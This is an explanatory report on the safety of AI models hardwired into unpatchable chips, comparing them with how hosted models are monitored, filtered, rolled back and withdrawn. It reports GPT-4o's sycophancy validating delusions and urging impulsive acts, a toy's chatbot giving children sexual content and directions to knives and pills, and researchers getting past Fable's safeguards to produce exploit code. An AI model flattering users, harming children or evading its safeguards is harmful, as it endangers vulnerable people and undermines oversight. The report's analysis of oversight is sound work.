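# Safety of AI Models Hardwired into Chips That Cannot Be Patched

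## What is a hardwired model, and what in it can still change?

A hardwired model is an AI model whose weights are built into the physical structure of a chip. Weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model responds. Developers store most models' weights in files, so if they learn that a model gives dangerous answers, they can train it further and replace the file on the same machines. A hardwired model's weights last as long as the chip does, so correcting the model requires changing something around the weights or making new chips.

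Hardwired models are one kind of fixed-weight deployment, in which a model's weights will not change while it is in use. In a hardwired model, the hardware prevents changes. In other deployments, the weights may stay fixed because the device has no network connection, the terms of a regulatory approval forbid changes, or the maker has ended support. Few studies have tested the safety of hardwired language models directly, so most of the evidence is by analogy with ordinary models, the low-level software that starts devices, and medical and embedded systems that stay in use for years after someone finds a flaw. The evidence about the chips themselves is direct, but nearly all of it comes from the company that makes them or from designs that exist only on paper and in simulation.

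### Why anyone would fix the weights

A language model writes one token, which is a word or a piece of a word, at a time. For each token, the processor takes a long list of numbers that represents the text so far and passes it through a few dozen layers. In every layer, it multiplies the list by large tables of weights and adds up the products. The processor uses the same tables for every token, although the list changes.

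In an ordinary computer, the tables sit in memory chips next to the processor, which has to fetch them again for each token. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Li, 2025), a proposal for a hardwired chip, calculates how much energy this uses. A model with seven billion 16-bit weights takes up 14 gigabytes. Moving one bit out of the memory common in phones and laptops uses about 20 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), so fetching the weights uses 14 × 10⁹ bytes × 8 bits per byte × 20 pJ per bit, or about 2.24 joules, for every token. Li estimates that on a GPU, the usual processor for AI, each multiplication with 8-bit weights uses 201 picojoules, of which the arithmetic itself uses 1 picojoule.

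Fetching also limits speed. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, reads its memory at 3.35 terabytes a second, according to the description of the test machine in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). At that rate, 14 gigabytes take about 4.2 milliseconds to arrive, so a single user can get at most roughly 240 tokens a second, however fast the arithmetic is.

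Operators commonly get around this in two ways. They can process many users' requests together, so that one fetch serves them all, and they can store each weight in fewer bits (quantization), which proportionally reduces the data fetched but can change how the model behaves. Li's energy comparison includes a separate fetch for every multiplication, so it leaves out the first method. This overstates the hardwired design's advantage over a busy data centre, but it is fair for a laptop with one user, which is the setting Li has in mind.

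Hardwiring is a more drastic approach that avoids moving weights from memory to the circuits that compute with them. If the weights never change, the chip can store them where it does the arithmetic.

### How wiring can hold a number

Chipmakers build a chip in layers, and each layer gets its pattern from a stencil called a photomask. In mask ROM, the oldest way of fixing data in a chip, this pattern encodes the data. For example, a connection where two wires cross can stand for a 1, and a missing connection for a 0. Changing a bit would require moving metal inside the finished chip.

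A designer can go further and shape the arithmetic circuit itself around the weight. Li gives the example of a weight of 0.375. In binary this is 0.011, that is, one quarter plus one eighth, so

0.375x = x/4 + x/8.

Dividing a binary number by four moves its digits two places to the right, and dividing by eight moves them three. These shifts need no logic gates, because the designer can connect each wire two or three places along. The circuit needs gates only to add the two results. If x is 40, the shifts give 10 and 5, and the adder gives 15, which is 0.375 × 40. Li counts 16 logic gates for this circuit, compared with 250 for a general multiplier that works for any weight.

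Changing this weight to 0.5 would require a different circuit, with a single shift of one place and no adder. The chip doesn't store 0.375 as a number that someone could overwrite. Li's method also rounds very small weights to zero and omits their circuits altogether, which Li expects to apply to 15 to 25 percent of the weights in a typical quantized model.

Hardwiring a model takes a lot of chip area because every weight needs its own circuit, whereas a conventional design can reuse the same few multipliers. Li tested the idea on an FPGA, a chip whose logic an engineer can rearrange. For a single artificial neuron with 64 inputs, the hardwired version needed 1.81 times less logic than the conventional one, well short of the 4.85 times that Li had calculated for custom silicon. For a small complete network of 16,384 weights, the hardwired version needed 15 times more logic than the conventional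 one and did not fit on the device. Li takes this as a reason to build custom chips. The result is also a fair measure of how much area hardwiring needs, and it explains why the first model to go into a commercial chip was a small one.

### The HC1

That chip is the HC1, from Taalas, a startup founded in Toronto in 2023. Taalas's co-founder and chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, presented it in *The path to ubiquitous AI* as a hardwired version of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with eight billion weights. Bajic gives its speed as about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, nearly ten times the best that other hardware then offered. *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference*, in The Next Platform, points out that Taalas ran those tests itself. Even so, the figure shows how much speed a chip can gain by not fetching weights from memory. At three bits each,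 eight billion weights fill 3 gigabytes, and reading them all for each token at that speed would take 51 terabytes a second, about fifteen times what the H100's memory can deliver.

Taalas has kept the chip's exact workings secret. According to The Next Platform, the weights sit in mask ROM, and Bajic says that one transistor both stores four bits and does the associated multiplication. The chip has 53 billion transistors and measures 815 square millimetres, close to the largest that current lithography can print in one piece, and the model's eight billion weights fill it. Meta released the model, Llama 3.1, in July 2024, about a year and a half before the chip appeared in February 2026, and Bajic concedes that the model is "clearly not on the leading edge".

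The model on the chip also differs from Meta's original. Taalas compressed the weights into a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers, and Bajic acknowledges some loss of quality compared with the same model on a GPU. Safety tests of the original may therefore not hold for the compressed copy.

Taalas reuses most of its chip design for each new model. The Next Platform reports that two metal layers differ from one model to the next, and SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) puts the total at more than a hundred layers. Taalas says it can go from a new model's weights to working cards in about two months. This makes the next batch of chips relatively easy to correct but doesn't help chips already in use.

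Next to the mask ROM, the HC1 has SRAM, a fast rewritable memory that holds the context and a set of LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters. The context is the working record of the conversation, including any instructions the operator puts before the user's text. Bajic notes that the context's maximum length is configurable.

An adapter leaves a table of weights W alone and adds a correction to its output. Where the chip would have computed Wx, it computes

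Wx + BAx,

in which B and A are two thin tables that someone has trained separately. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 16, meaning that B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, holds 131,072, which is less than one percent of that. The small size is what makes adapters practical on a chip with little rewritable memory, but it also limits them. The original Wx always stays in the sum. To replace an arbitrary table entirely, the adapter's rank would have to rise to 4,096, and B and A together would then hold twice as many numbers as W itself. Whether a thin correction is enough to repair unsafe behaviour is something only experiments can settle.

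Context and adapters share the same SRAM, so a larger adapter presumably leaves less room for conversation. Bajic's announcement doesn't give the size of that memory or of the largest adapter it can hold. SRAM also loses its contents when the power goes off, so an adapter has to be stored elsewhere, such as on the host computer's disk, and software has to reload it at every start. If the software fails to load it, the chip runs the factory model without the adapter.

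So far this problem has been manageable because Taalas launched the HC1 as a chatbot demonstration and a paid online service, with the chips in servers it controls. It can withdraw a bad model by switching off the machines. It would lose that direct control if it shipped the chips to customers. The Next Platform imagines model developers ordering "a few hundred thousand to a few million" of them.

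### From Taalas to AMD

Sources differ on how far along the technology is. Bajic calls the HC1 a first product, released as a beta. SiliconANGLE calls it a test chip, and heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* describes it as a technology demonstrator. At the launch, Bajic promised a second model on the same platform for spring 2026, a mid-sized one trained to reason step by step. A frontier model would follow on a second-generation chip, the HC2, with deployment in the winter. The HC2 would use standard 4-bit numbers instead of the HC1's unusual format, and The Next Platform reports that each chip would hold up to 20 billion weights.

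At that density, a large model needs many chips. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion weights, would need about 34. Taalas has published speed figures of around 12,000 tokens a second per user for this setup, but they come from a simulation, according to kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*. They are weaker evidence than the HC1's own results, which developers could at least check against a running service.

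On 6 August 2026, AMD (2026) announced an agreement to buy Taalas. It plans to build the technology into its own AI accelerators and sell systems that combine it with its Instinct GPUs. The sale closed on 17 November for about $2.9 billion in cash and stock, according to *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026). Up to $1.4 billion of that depends on conditions the article does not specify. Three days later, LeMagIT's *Puces IA* (2026) noted that no one outside the company yet knew how AMD meant to fit the chips into its product range.

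Neither the HC2 nor the promised second model appears to have come out by early December 2026, so the HC1 remains the main working example, and its model is far weaker than those that now cause most concern. The purchase matters mainly because it could take hardwired models beyond a demonstration by a startup with 25 employees. AMD sells processors for data centres, personal computers, games consoles and embedded devices, and could choose to put hardwired models into any of them, though it mentioned only data-centre systems in its announcement.

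### What the research designs leave open

Other designs differ in which parts are fixed and which can be rewritten, and this matters more for safety than the speed figures the designers emphasize.

Liu and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, designed the HNLPU, a 16-chip system with OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss 120B hardwired into it. That model has about fifteen times as many weights as the HC1 holds. The researchers completed a detailed layout and simulated the system, but nobody has built it.

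The HNLPU relies on the fact that a 4-bit weight can take only 16 different values. A neuron in this model has 2,880 inputs, and a conventional circuit would multiply each of them by its own weight. Liu and colleagues instead give each neuron 16 regions, one for every possible value, and run a wire from each input to the region that matches its weight. The region adds up whatever arrives and multiplies the total once. With three inputs and weights of 3, 5 and 3, for example,

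3x₁ + 5x₂ + 3x₃ = 3(x₁ + x₃) + 5x₂.

Each weight in this design is set by where a wire ends. These wires all run in four of the upper metal layers, so the 16 chips are identical underneath and can share most of their photomasks.

Very little of the HNLPU can be changed. Its rewritable memory holds the record of the conversation and the embedding tables, which turn each token into the list of numbers that the layers work on. These tables are learned in training like the other weights, so a small part of the model is technically rewritable. In the current design, an operator can't adjust the model's output with an adapter or change the rule for choosing the next token. Liu and colleagues list LoRA adapters and programmable token selection as future work, and say they see no obvious technical obstacle to either. Their cost calculations include a scenario in which new chips are made every year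 to update the weights. In that scenario, the model itself would normally be corrected once a year.

Li's Immutable Tensor Architecture is near the opposite end. It divides the work between a hardwired chip, which has no rewritable memory, and an ordinary host computer. The chip does the multiplications by fixed weights. The host turns text into tokens, keeps the record of the conversation and computes attention, the step in which the model weighs earlier parts of the text against each other. For every token, the chip sends back a score for each of the 32,000 entries in the model's vocabulary, and the host selects one using software that someone can update or remove.

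Running attention on the host processor leaves it open to change but slows the system. Li estimates that the hardwired part would take 64 microseconds per token, while attention on a standard laptop processor would take 50 to 100 milliseconds, limiting the whole system to 10 to 20 tokens a second. Li's remedies, such as keeping the record of the conversation on the chip or hardwiring some patterns of attention, would move work off the host. Makers of a commercial version would have the same reason to do this, so their version would probably be harder to change than the one in the paper.

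Li calls immutability the primary limitation. Li argues that the design suits models that stay in service for a year or two between updates, such as those for medical diagnosis and legal document analysis. From a safety standpoint, those are odd uses for a model that can't be corrected. Li also acknowledges that the pace of releases challenges the assumption of a year or two between updates, since Meta released Llama 3.1 three months after Llama 3.

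As a compromise, Li suggests a hybrid in which about 60 to 70 percent of the weights stay hardwired and the rest go into SRAM, where the owner could retrain them. Li expects the chip to keep 70 to 80 percent of its energy advantage. The hybrid would allow far more retraining than an adapter, but it would need a lot of chip area. In a model with seven billion 4-bit weights, 30 percent of the weights take up 8.4 billion bits. At Li's figure of 0.3 square micrometres per bit of SRAM, they would cover about 2,500 square millimetres, roughly the area of three HC1 chips. Li does not estimate the hybrid's cost. The area estimates for the basic design already look optimistic, because Li gives a chip for a model of 1.1 billion weights a final size of 520 square millimetres, slightly less than the 528 that the same calculation gives for storing the weights alone.

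Three further research designs, ROMA, BitROM and TOM, keep the base weights in read-only memory with adapters beside them, as the HC1 does. Adapters are thus the most common way to allow changes in this small field. Designers favour them because they let one chip serve several purposes, and any use in repairing a safety flaw would be a by-product.

### Degrees of fixity

Weights can be impossible to correct even when they are not hardwired. The table lists five situations, starting with the one in which the weights physically cannot be changed.

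| What keeps the weights as they are | What it would take to change them |
|---|---|
| Mask ROM or wiring: the factory sets the weights as it makes the chip | A new chip |
| Write-once memory: someone programs the weights after manufacture, and each cell accepts one permanent change | A new chip for units already programmed; blank units can take a corrected model |
| No connection: the weights sit in rewritable memory, but no update can reach the device over a network | A visit to the device, or its return to the maker |
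| Regulatory approval: the approval covers one version of the model | Whatever further approval the regulator requires, and then an ordinary update |
| End of support: the maker no longer issues updates | A maker willing to resume, or an owner with the access and skill to do the work |

A user may not notice any difference between these on the day someone discovers a flaw, because the device goes on behaving as it did. The differences appear over the following weeks, in what the maker can do. If the model is locked by regulatory approval, the maker can prepare a correction and ask the regulator to hurry. If the product has no connection, the maker can send technicians, at some expense. If the model is in mask ROM, the maker can't correct it and has to change what surrounds the model or replace the hardware. Write-once memory has one advantage over mask ROM: chips that are still blank when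 the model turns out to be faulty can still be used. None of the designs above uses it for the weights.

These situations can also combine, and together they are worse than any one alone. An HC1 in a server has rewritable memory for adapters and a network connection that can deliver new ones. The same chip in an appliance without a connection would still have the memory, but someone would have to install each new adapter by hand. After support ends, there might be no new adapters to install. How much of a model can change in practice therefore depends on the product around the chip as well as on the chip.

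Some chips that are often discussed alongside hardwired ones do not belong on this scale, because they load their weights like any other computer. They either fix a model's architecture, meaning the sequence of operations it performs, or are merely very specialised. Liu and colleagues name Sohu, from the startup Etched, as the most specialised of them. It has the operations of the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, built into the chip, but not the weights of any particular model. Chips from Groq and Cerebras load the weights into on-chip SRAM before they start work. OpenAI's chip, Jalapeño, can also load different weights. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reported benchmark results on it for DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2.5 and an open model of OpenAI's own. An operator who finds a flaw in a model on one of these chips can load a corrected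 version the same day, as long as the chip supports its architecture.

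## How are unsafe models corrected today?

Loading a corrected version is one step in a longer process. When a company runs a hosted model, which users reach over a network, every question and answer passes through the company's machines. The company can study them, block some of them, change the model or stop answering. Most safety practices for language models developed around hosted models. The three cases below involve hosted models, so they apply to hardwired ones only by analogy.

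### The correction cycle

A correction begins when someone notices a problem. Operators review their logs, and many run classifiers, smaller models that flag requests and answers that look harmful. Users and outside researchers also report faults. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, keeps customers' data from its Fable 5 model for 30 days to study and counter jailbreaks, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

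The operator then limits the damage, often before anyone knows the cause. The fastest tool is the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the user's text. Editing it requires no training, even to add information missing from the weights. Willison (2026) reproduces one such addition, a notice about events of June 2026, which happened after Claude's training data ended. An operator can also make a classifier stricter or close the accounts of users who break its rules.

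If an earlier version of an unsafe model behaved well, the operator can restore it, because the old weights are still on file. Otherwise the operator has to train the model further. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this for ChatGPT. OpenAI trains a base model on examples of good answers, then has the model answer prompts and scores each answer with reward signals, such as whether it is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. The training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year in ChatGPT, each with new training of this kind.

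The operator tests the new version before releasing it. OpenAI used automated test sets, hands-on trials by staff, and safety tests that could block a launch. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. If the repair fails or takes too long, the operator can withdraw access to the model.

Only the repair changes the weights. The other steps act on the model's input and output text, or on who may use the model. Hardwiring therefore directly rules out only the repair, while the other steps depend on whether the model still runs on machines the operator controls.

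### GPT-4o: four days to a full rollback

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, and OpenAI found that besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints that the model supported even delusions and destructive ideas. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

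OpenAI watched the early signals over the weekend and decided by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. The first correction therefore came roughly two days after the update had reached everyone, and the full rollback after about four.

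The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its tests did not detect the effect. The automated results looked good, and users in the A/B test liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

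A maker planning to hardwire that version could have run all the same tests and still sent it to the factory, because the fault became clear only in mass use. A hardwired model reaches mass use only after it has been manufactured.

The maker of a sold device could not have restored the earlier weights, since the chip would hold only one version. The Sunday-night change would have worked only if the device kept its instructions in rewritable memory and could receive new ones. The maker might also have taken much longer to notice the problem, because a device with 100,000 owners has one user for every 5,000 that ChatGPT had, and its maker may never see their conversations.

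### Kumma: a toy with someone else's model

Kumma, a $99 talking teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, got its answers from GPT-4o over the internet by default. On 13 November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported that the bear had discussed sexual topics in graphic detail with the group's researchers and told them where to find knives, pills and matches, according to Malay Mail's *Singapore‑based FoloToy’s ‘Kumma’ AI teddy bear back on sale* (2025).

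By the next day OpenAI had cut off FoloToy's access to its models. PIRG announced this on 14 November, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025). An OpenAI spokesperson says in Veltman (2025), *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn*, that the company monitors every developer who uses its models and enforces its rules on them. But the suspension followed PIRG's report, which suggests that OpenAI's own monitoring had either missed the bear's conversations or not led to action. Operators may therefore need outside reports to correct unsafe models, even when they monitor how their models are used.

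FoloToy also suspended sales of all its products. It resumed them on Monday 24 November after what it called a full week of review, and said it had added safety rules through its cloud system. R.J. Cross, a co-author of the PIRG report, said in Futurism's *Bear Market* that a week seemed "on the short side". Accounts differ on which model the bear then used. An AFP report in Malay Mail said FoloToy's website named Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. In *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, Landymore found two of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 models among the options on the portal where owners choose a model. Neither company confirmed that OpenAI had restored access.

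OpenAI's suspension also applied only to its own models. Landymore reports that the advice about knives, pills and matches came up in tests with a model from another developer, Mistral, which owners could select instead of GPT-4o. Only FoloToy, which controlled the bear's connection to all of the models, could deal with every one of them.

If FoloToy's Kumma teddy bear had run on a hardwired model, PIRG's researchers could still have found the same faults, because they found them by talking to the toy. But OpenAI could not have cut off FoloToy's access, FoloToy could not have switched the bear to another model, and new rules in the cloud would not have changed answers generated on the bear's own chip. FoloToy could still have stopped selling the bear, but those already sold would have kept the same faults.

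Retailers have since played a larger role. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that Amazon removed a number of children's chatbot toys from its website about ten days after more than 150 organisations and experts had asked it and eBay to do so. Fairplay, a campaign group, said Amazon had missed a few. *Breaking News* (Verghese, 2026) announced on 4 December that eBay was also removing such toys. Delisting a product prevents new sales but does not affect units already sold.

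Cutting off access to the model may be the only measure left when a product's maker is unknown. Stan (2026), in *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds*, describes a plush toy for three-year-olds that answered a question about sex with a message for people at risk of self-harm. Nobody could find out who made it. If a toy like that relies on a hosted model, the model's provider can at least close the account behind it, but if the model were hardwired, there would be no provider to ask.

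### Fable and Mythos: withdrawn within hours

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

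The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit them. Anthropic disputed that this justified a withdrawal. In its own tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but it named the models, so others could check the results.

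Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier to detect the reported technique, and says it blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the government first let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July, nearly nineteen days after the suspension.

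Anthropic describes no change to the model's weights. The repair was a separate program between the user and the model, and an operator could put the same program in front of a hardwired model. This case is therefore more encouraging for hardwired models than the GPT-4o rollback, at least where the operator still runs the hardware.

The suspension would have been impossible if the model had been hardwired into devices already sold. The order could have stopped further exports of the chips, but owners would have kept using the ones they had. The new classifier would have worked only on devices with rewritable memory for it, enough computing power to run it and a way to receive it. Passing blocked requests to another model would have required a connection or a second model on the device. Anthropic also could not have gone back through 30 days of conversations to see who else had used the technique.

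Regulators worry about a model that nobody can withdraw, but that permanence is attractive to a hospital or a factory. If Anthropic was right about the risk, its customers lost a useful and reasonably safe model for almost three weeks, while owners of a hardwired copy could have kept using it. Silicon Sands News (2026), a newsletter for investors and executives, points out that the government kept the power to reimpose the controls, and advises companies to measure how many days they would need to switch to a different model.

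### Who can act, in five kinds of deployment

The cases suggest asking of any deployment whether anyone can change the model's weights and who controls the machine they run on. The second question is easy to get wrong. The Kumma bear was sold to customers, but its model ran on a server, so it could be corrected in the same way as ChatGPT.

| Deployment | Who can detect a problem | Who can change the model's behaviour | Who can withdraw the model |
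|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted on ordinary chips | The operator, from logs and classifiers; also users and researchers | The operator, by any means, including new weights | The operator, within hours |
| Hosted on hardwired chips | The operator, from logs and classifiers; also users and researchers | The operator, through instructions, filters and any adapters the chip accepts; new weights require new chips | The operator, within hours |
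| On a device with updates | Users and researchers; the maker only if the device reports back | The maker, once the device installs an update | The maker, if the device installs an update that removes the model |
| Downloaded open weights | Whoever runs a copy, and researchers with copies of their own | Whoever runs a copy | Each holder, for that copy only; the developer can merely stop offering the file |
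| Hardwired in a sold device | Users and researchers; the maker only if the device reports back | Nobody, as far as the weights go; the maker or owner, for anything around them that is rewritable | The owner, by no longer using it; the maker, only with a built-in switch or by getting the device back |

A model hardwired into a chip can still be monitored if a company runs it on its own servers. Taalas offered its HC1 chip this way, through an online service. Developers had to apply for access, so Taalas could turn people away, and it could log and filter conversations because it ran the servers. It is unclear how much of this Taalas did, and Bajic's announcement does not mention safety monitoring.

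Most of the corrections in the three cases would have worked on such a service. OpenAI could have changed the system prompt on Sunday night. It could also have gone back to the earlier GPT-4o if it had kept enough chips of that version plugged in. A retrained model would have to wait for new chips, which Taalas says take about two months. Until then, an operator would have to rely on filters or send its users to a model on ordinary chips.

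The financial loss might discourage a company from withdrawing an unsafe hardwired model. A company that withdraws a model from its GPUs can use them for another one the same day, but chips with a hardwired model can run nothing else, so the company has to write them off. This gives it a reason to keep adding filters to a model that it ought to retire. No such case has come up yet, since Taalas has offered only one small model.

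A phone maker can correct an unsafe model on its phones by sending an update that replaces the model's weights. If conversations stay on the phone, however, the maker may learn of a fault only from complaints. The update also reaches users at different times, and some never receive it.

A developer that releases a model's weights gives up control of it on the day of release. *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, a forum post from 2026, notes that only someone who controls the server can screen a model's inputs and outputs, so downloaded copies generally lack these protections. Silicon Sands News observes that nobody can unpublish a file after hundreds of thousands of downloads, and that an organisation running its own copy takes over the patching and security reviews. The US government could get Fable switched off worldwide in an evening, but it cannot do the same to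 files that people have already downloaded. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that matched Fable's results in Anthropic's tests, comes from Moonshot, a Chinese developer that releases open weights.

The forum post proposes that GPUs refuse to load any model without a safety certificate, though it acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to establish that a model should get one. A hardwired chip never loads any weights, so the only comparable place to check its model is the factory.

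### Chips compared with downloadable files

*AI baked into silicon*, a post published on the Falk AI blog soon after the HC1's launch, argues that hardwired chips share many security properties with open-weight models, including no central oversight, no log of use, and no way for the maker to revoke access or send out a correction. This accurately describes a chip that a customer has taken home, but not the service that Taalas launched. The post also slightly overstates the likeness, because a maker can ask customers to return a chip, though they may not comply, and there is no equivalent for a file.

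The post draws two distinctions between them. One is that people can retrain an open-weight model, including to remove its safety training. The HC1's adapter memory makes similar changes possible. The post expects these to be harder but within reach of someone with resources, and once a method exists, it will spread.

The other advantage is that nobody can copy a chip the way they copy a file. A downloaded model can reach millions of people at almost no cost, whereas each person who wants to misuse a hardwired one needs a physical chip. How much this helps depends on which model the chip contains. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 8B, the model in the HC1, so a shortage of chips limits only how many people can run it at the HC1's speed. The advantage would matter much more for a model whose developer had never released the weights, as long as nobody could read them out of the chip.

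*AI baked into silicon* also suggests that the models' small size limits some risks. The cheapest chips will spread furthest, and they will hold the weakest models, which are unlikely to give meaningful help to someone trying to make a dangerous pathogen. The post presents persuasion as a greater concern, since someone could buy a few thousand cheap devices and use them to run a disinformation campaign. The protection from small size may not last, because the post also describes a way to fit stronger models on a chip by training them from the start with weights that can only be +1, 0 or −1. Such weights take fewer transistors and reduce every multiplication to an addition or a subtraction.

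Makers may have little incentive to solve these problems because, as the post points out, a gadget whose model never improves gives its owner a reason to buy next year's. The post calls for thorough safety testing before a model goes into millions of chips, but acknowledges that current test methods are far from comprehensive. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o supports this.

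## What happened when chips and firmware had flaws that could not be rewritten?

Chipmakers have often sold products with permanent faults, and have usually had to work around the fault or replace the hardware. None of the cases below involves a language model, so they are evidence only by analogy. The closest precedent is a fault in Intel's Pentium processor, because it lay in a table of numbers built into the silicon, as a fault in a hardwired model would.

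### The Pentium division bug

Intel released the Pentium in 1993 with a faster method of division. The processor works out an answer digit by digit, as in long division on paper, but it picks each digit from a table. The table has 2,048 entries, and each holds one of the digits −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. To find the right entry, the processor uses rough values of the divisor, d, and of the amount still to be divided, p. It then subtracts and moves on to the next digit:

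new p = 4 × (p − digit × d).

The method tolerates a digit that is slightly off, because the next one can compensate, but p must stay between −8/3 and 8/3 times d. If p is 2.5 times d, the correct digit is 2, and the new p is 4 × (2.5 − 2) = 2 times d, which is within the limit. If the table gives 0 instead, the new p is 10 times d, and no later digit can bring it back within the limit.

Five entries in the Pentium's division table held 0 when they should have held 2. Intel said a script had dropped them while copying the table into the chip's design. Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, read the table off the chip under a microscope and found sixteen missing entries, eleven of which the processor can never reach. The pattern fits a mathematical mistake in one of the table's boundaries rather than a copying error. The Pentium had a circuit that read out and checked the whole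 table, but the check passed because the table held what Intel had intended. A factory test of a hardwired model would have the same weakness, since it can confirm that the chip carries the weights in the file but not that those weights are safe.

Intel found a division fault in its Pentium processor in mid-1994. Only about one in nine billion random divisions went wrong, so the company considered the fault trivial and quietly corrected the design for later chips. In October Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor, noticed errors in a calculation with prime numbers and traced them to the processor. Three Pentium computers gave the wrong answer for 1 divided by 824,633,702,441, while older machines got it right. After Intel's technical support dismissed him, he emailed a dozen magazines and individuals.

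When the trade press picked up the story in November, Intel said it would replace chips only for customers who convinced an Intel engineer that they needed the accuracy. Intel's response turned a technical story into a national one. IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers on 12 December. A week later Intel offered every owner a new chip, at a cost of $475 million. Tom's Hardware's *It's been 30 years since Intel's infamous Pentium FDIV bug reared its ugly head* traces that figure to Intel's annual report for 1994.

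Intel and IBM gave very different estimates of how often a typical user would meet the fault. Intel estimated once in 27,000 years, which implies about 900 divisions a day at one error per nine billion divisions. IBM estimated once every few days, using numbers more likely to trigger the fault. Shirriff mostly sides with Intel and believes that only Nicely ever noticed the fault in real work. But the error was repeatable, so anyone who typed in the right pair of numbers could see it. Ken Shoemaker, a Pentium engineer, has suggested that this is why the outcry grew so large. Hardwired models would have a worse version of this problem. A failure that occurs once in a billion ordinary prompts can occur almost every time for someone who knows which prompt to use, and people have more reason to look for prompts that defeat a model's safety training than for numbers that a processor divides incorrectly.

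Intel made a simple repair by putting a 2 in every unused entry, which removed the jagged boundary where the mistake lay and made the circuit about a third smaller. But only new chips had the repair. Intel could not use the Pentium's microcode, the built-in instructions a processor follows to carry out complicated operations, to get around the bad table, because the microcode was also in ROM.

The Pentium Pro of 1995 had a small rewritable memory beside its microcode ROM, with room for 60 replacement instructions. Intel had added this memory to help its engineers with debugging, and realized after the division bug that it could also be used for repairs. The computer's start-up software loads the replacements each time the machine is switched on, much as a server must reload an adapter into Taalas's HC1. Intel has since used microcode updates against problems as serious as Spectre, a family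 of security flaws that became public in 2018.

### Boot ROM flaws

A phone or computer still needs some code that nobody can replace. When the device starts, it first runs this code, stored in the boot ROM, to check that the next program comes from the maker. That program checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. A flaw in the boot ROM may let an attacker run other code before any of the later checks.

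The best-known case is checkm8, a flaw in Apple's boot ROM that a researcher known as axi0mX published with working code in September 2019. Hatleback, Dormann and Manion describe it in a security note for the CERT Coordination Center. The flaw affects every iPhone from the 4S to the X, and some iPads, watches and other devices. Trend Micro's *Permanent Jailbreak on iPhones Possible Using Checkm8 Unpatchable Exploit* puts the number of affected devices in the hundreds of millions.

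An attacker has to connect the device to a computer with a cable while it starts. The attacker's changes disappear at the next restart, and the owner's protected data stays locked without the PIN or fingerprint. According to the CERT note, only replacing the device guarantees protection.

Apple corrected the flaw in newer chips but kept selling devices with the old ones. Trail of Bits' *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019) noted that the iPhone 8 and some iPads and iPods were still on sale, and that securing them would take new photomasks and new versions of the devices. Trail of Bits thought this unlikely, because Apple had not released a corrected iPhone 4 after an earlier boot ROM flaw. Apple sold the iPod touch, which has one of the affected chips, until 2022, nearly three years after the flaw became public.

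In 2026 Paradigm Shift, a European security firm, published a similar flaw, usbliter8, in the next two generations of chips. According to SecurityWeek, it affects iPhones with Apple's A12 and A13 chips and two generations of Apple Watch. Exploiting it also requires a physical connection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* notes that an operating system update cannot fully correct the flaw. PhoneArena's *Two more legacy iPhone processors are affected by latest variation of Apple hardware flaw* reports that passcodes and encrypted data remain safe, and that the only remedy Paradigm Shift offers is a newer phone. Apple released the affected chips in 2018 and 2019, so the flaw was about seven years old when the public learned of it.

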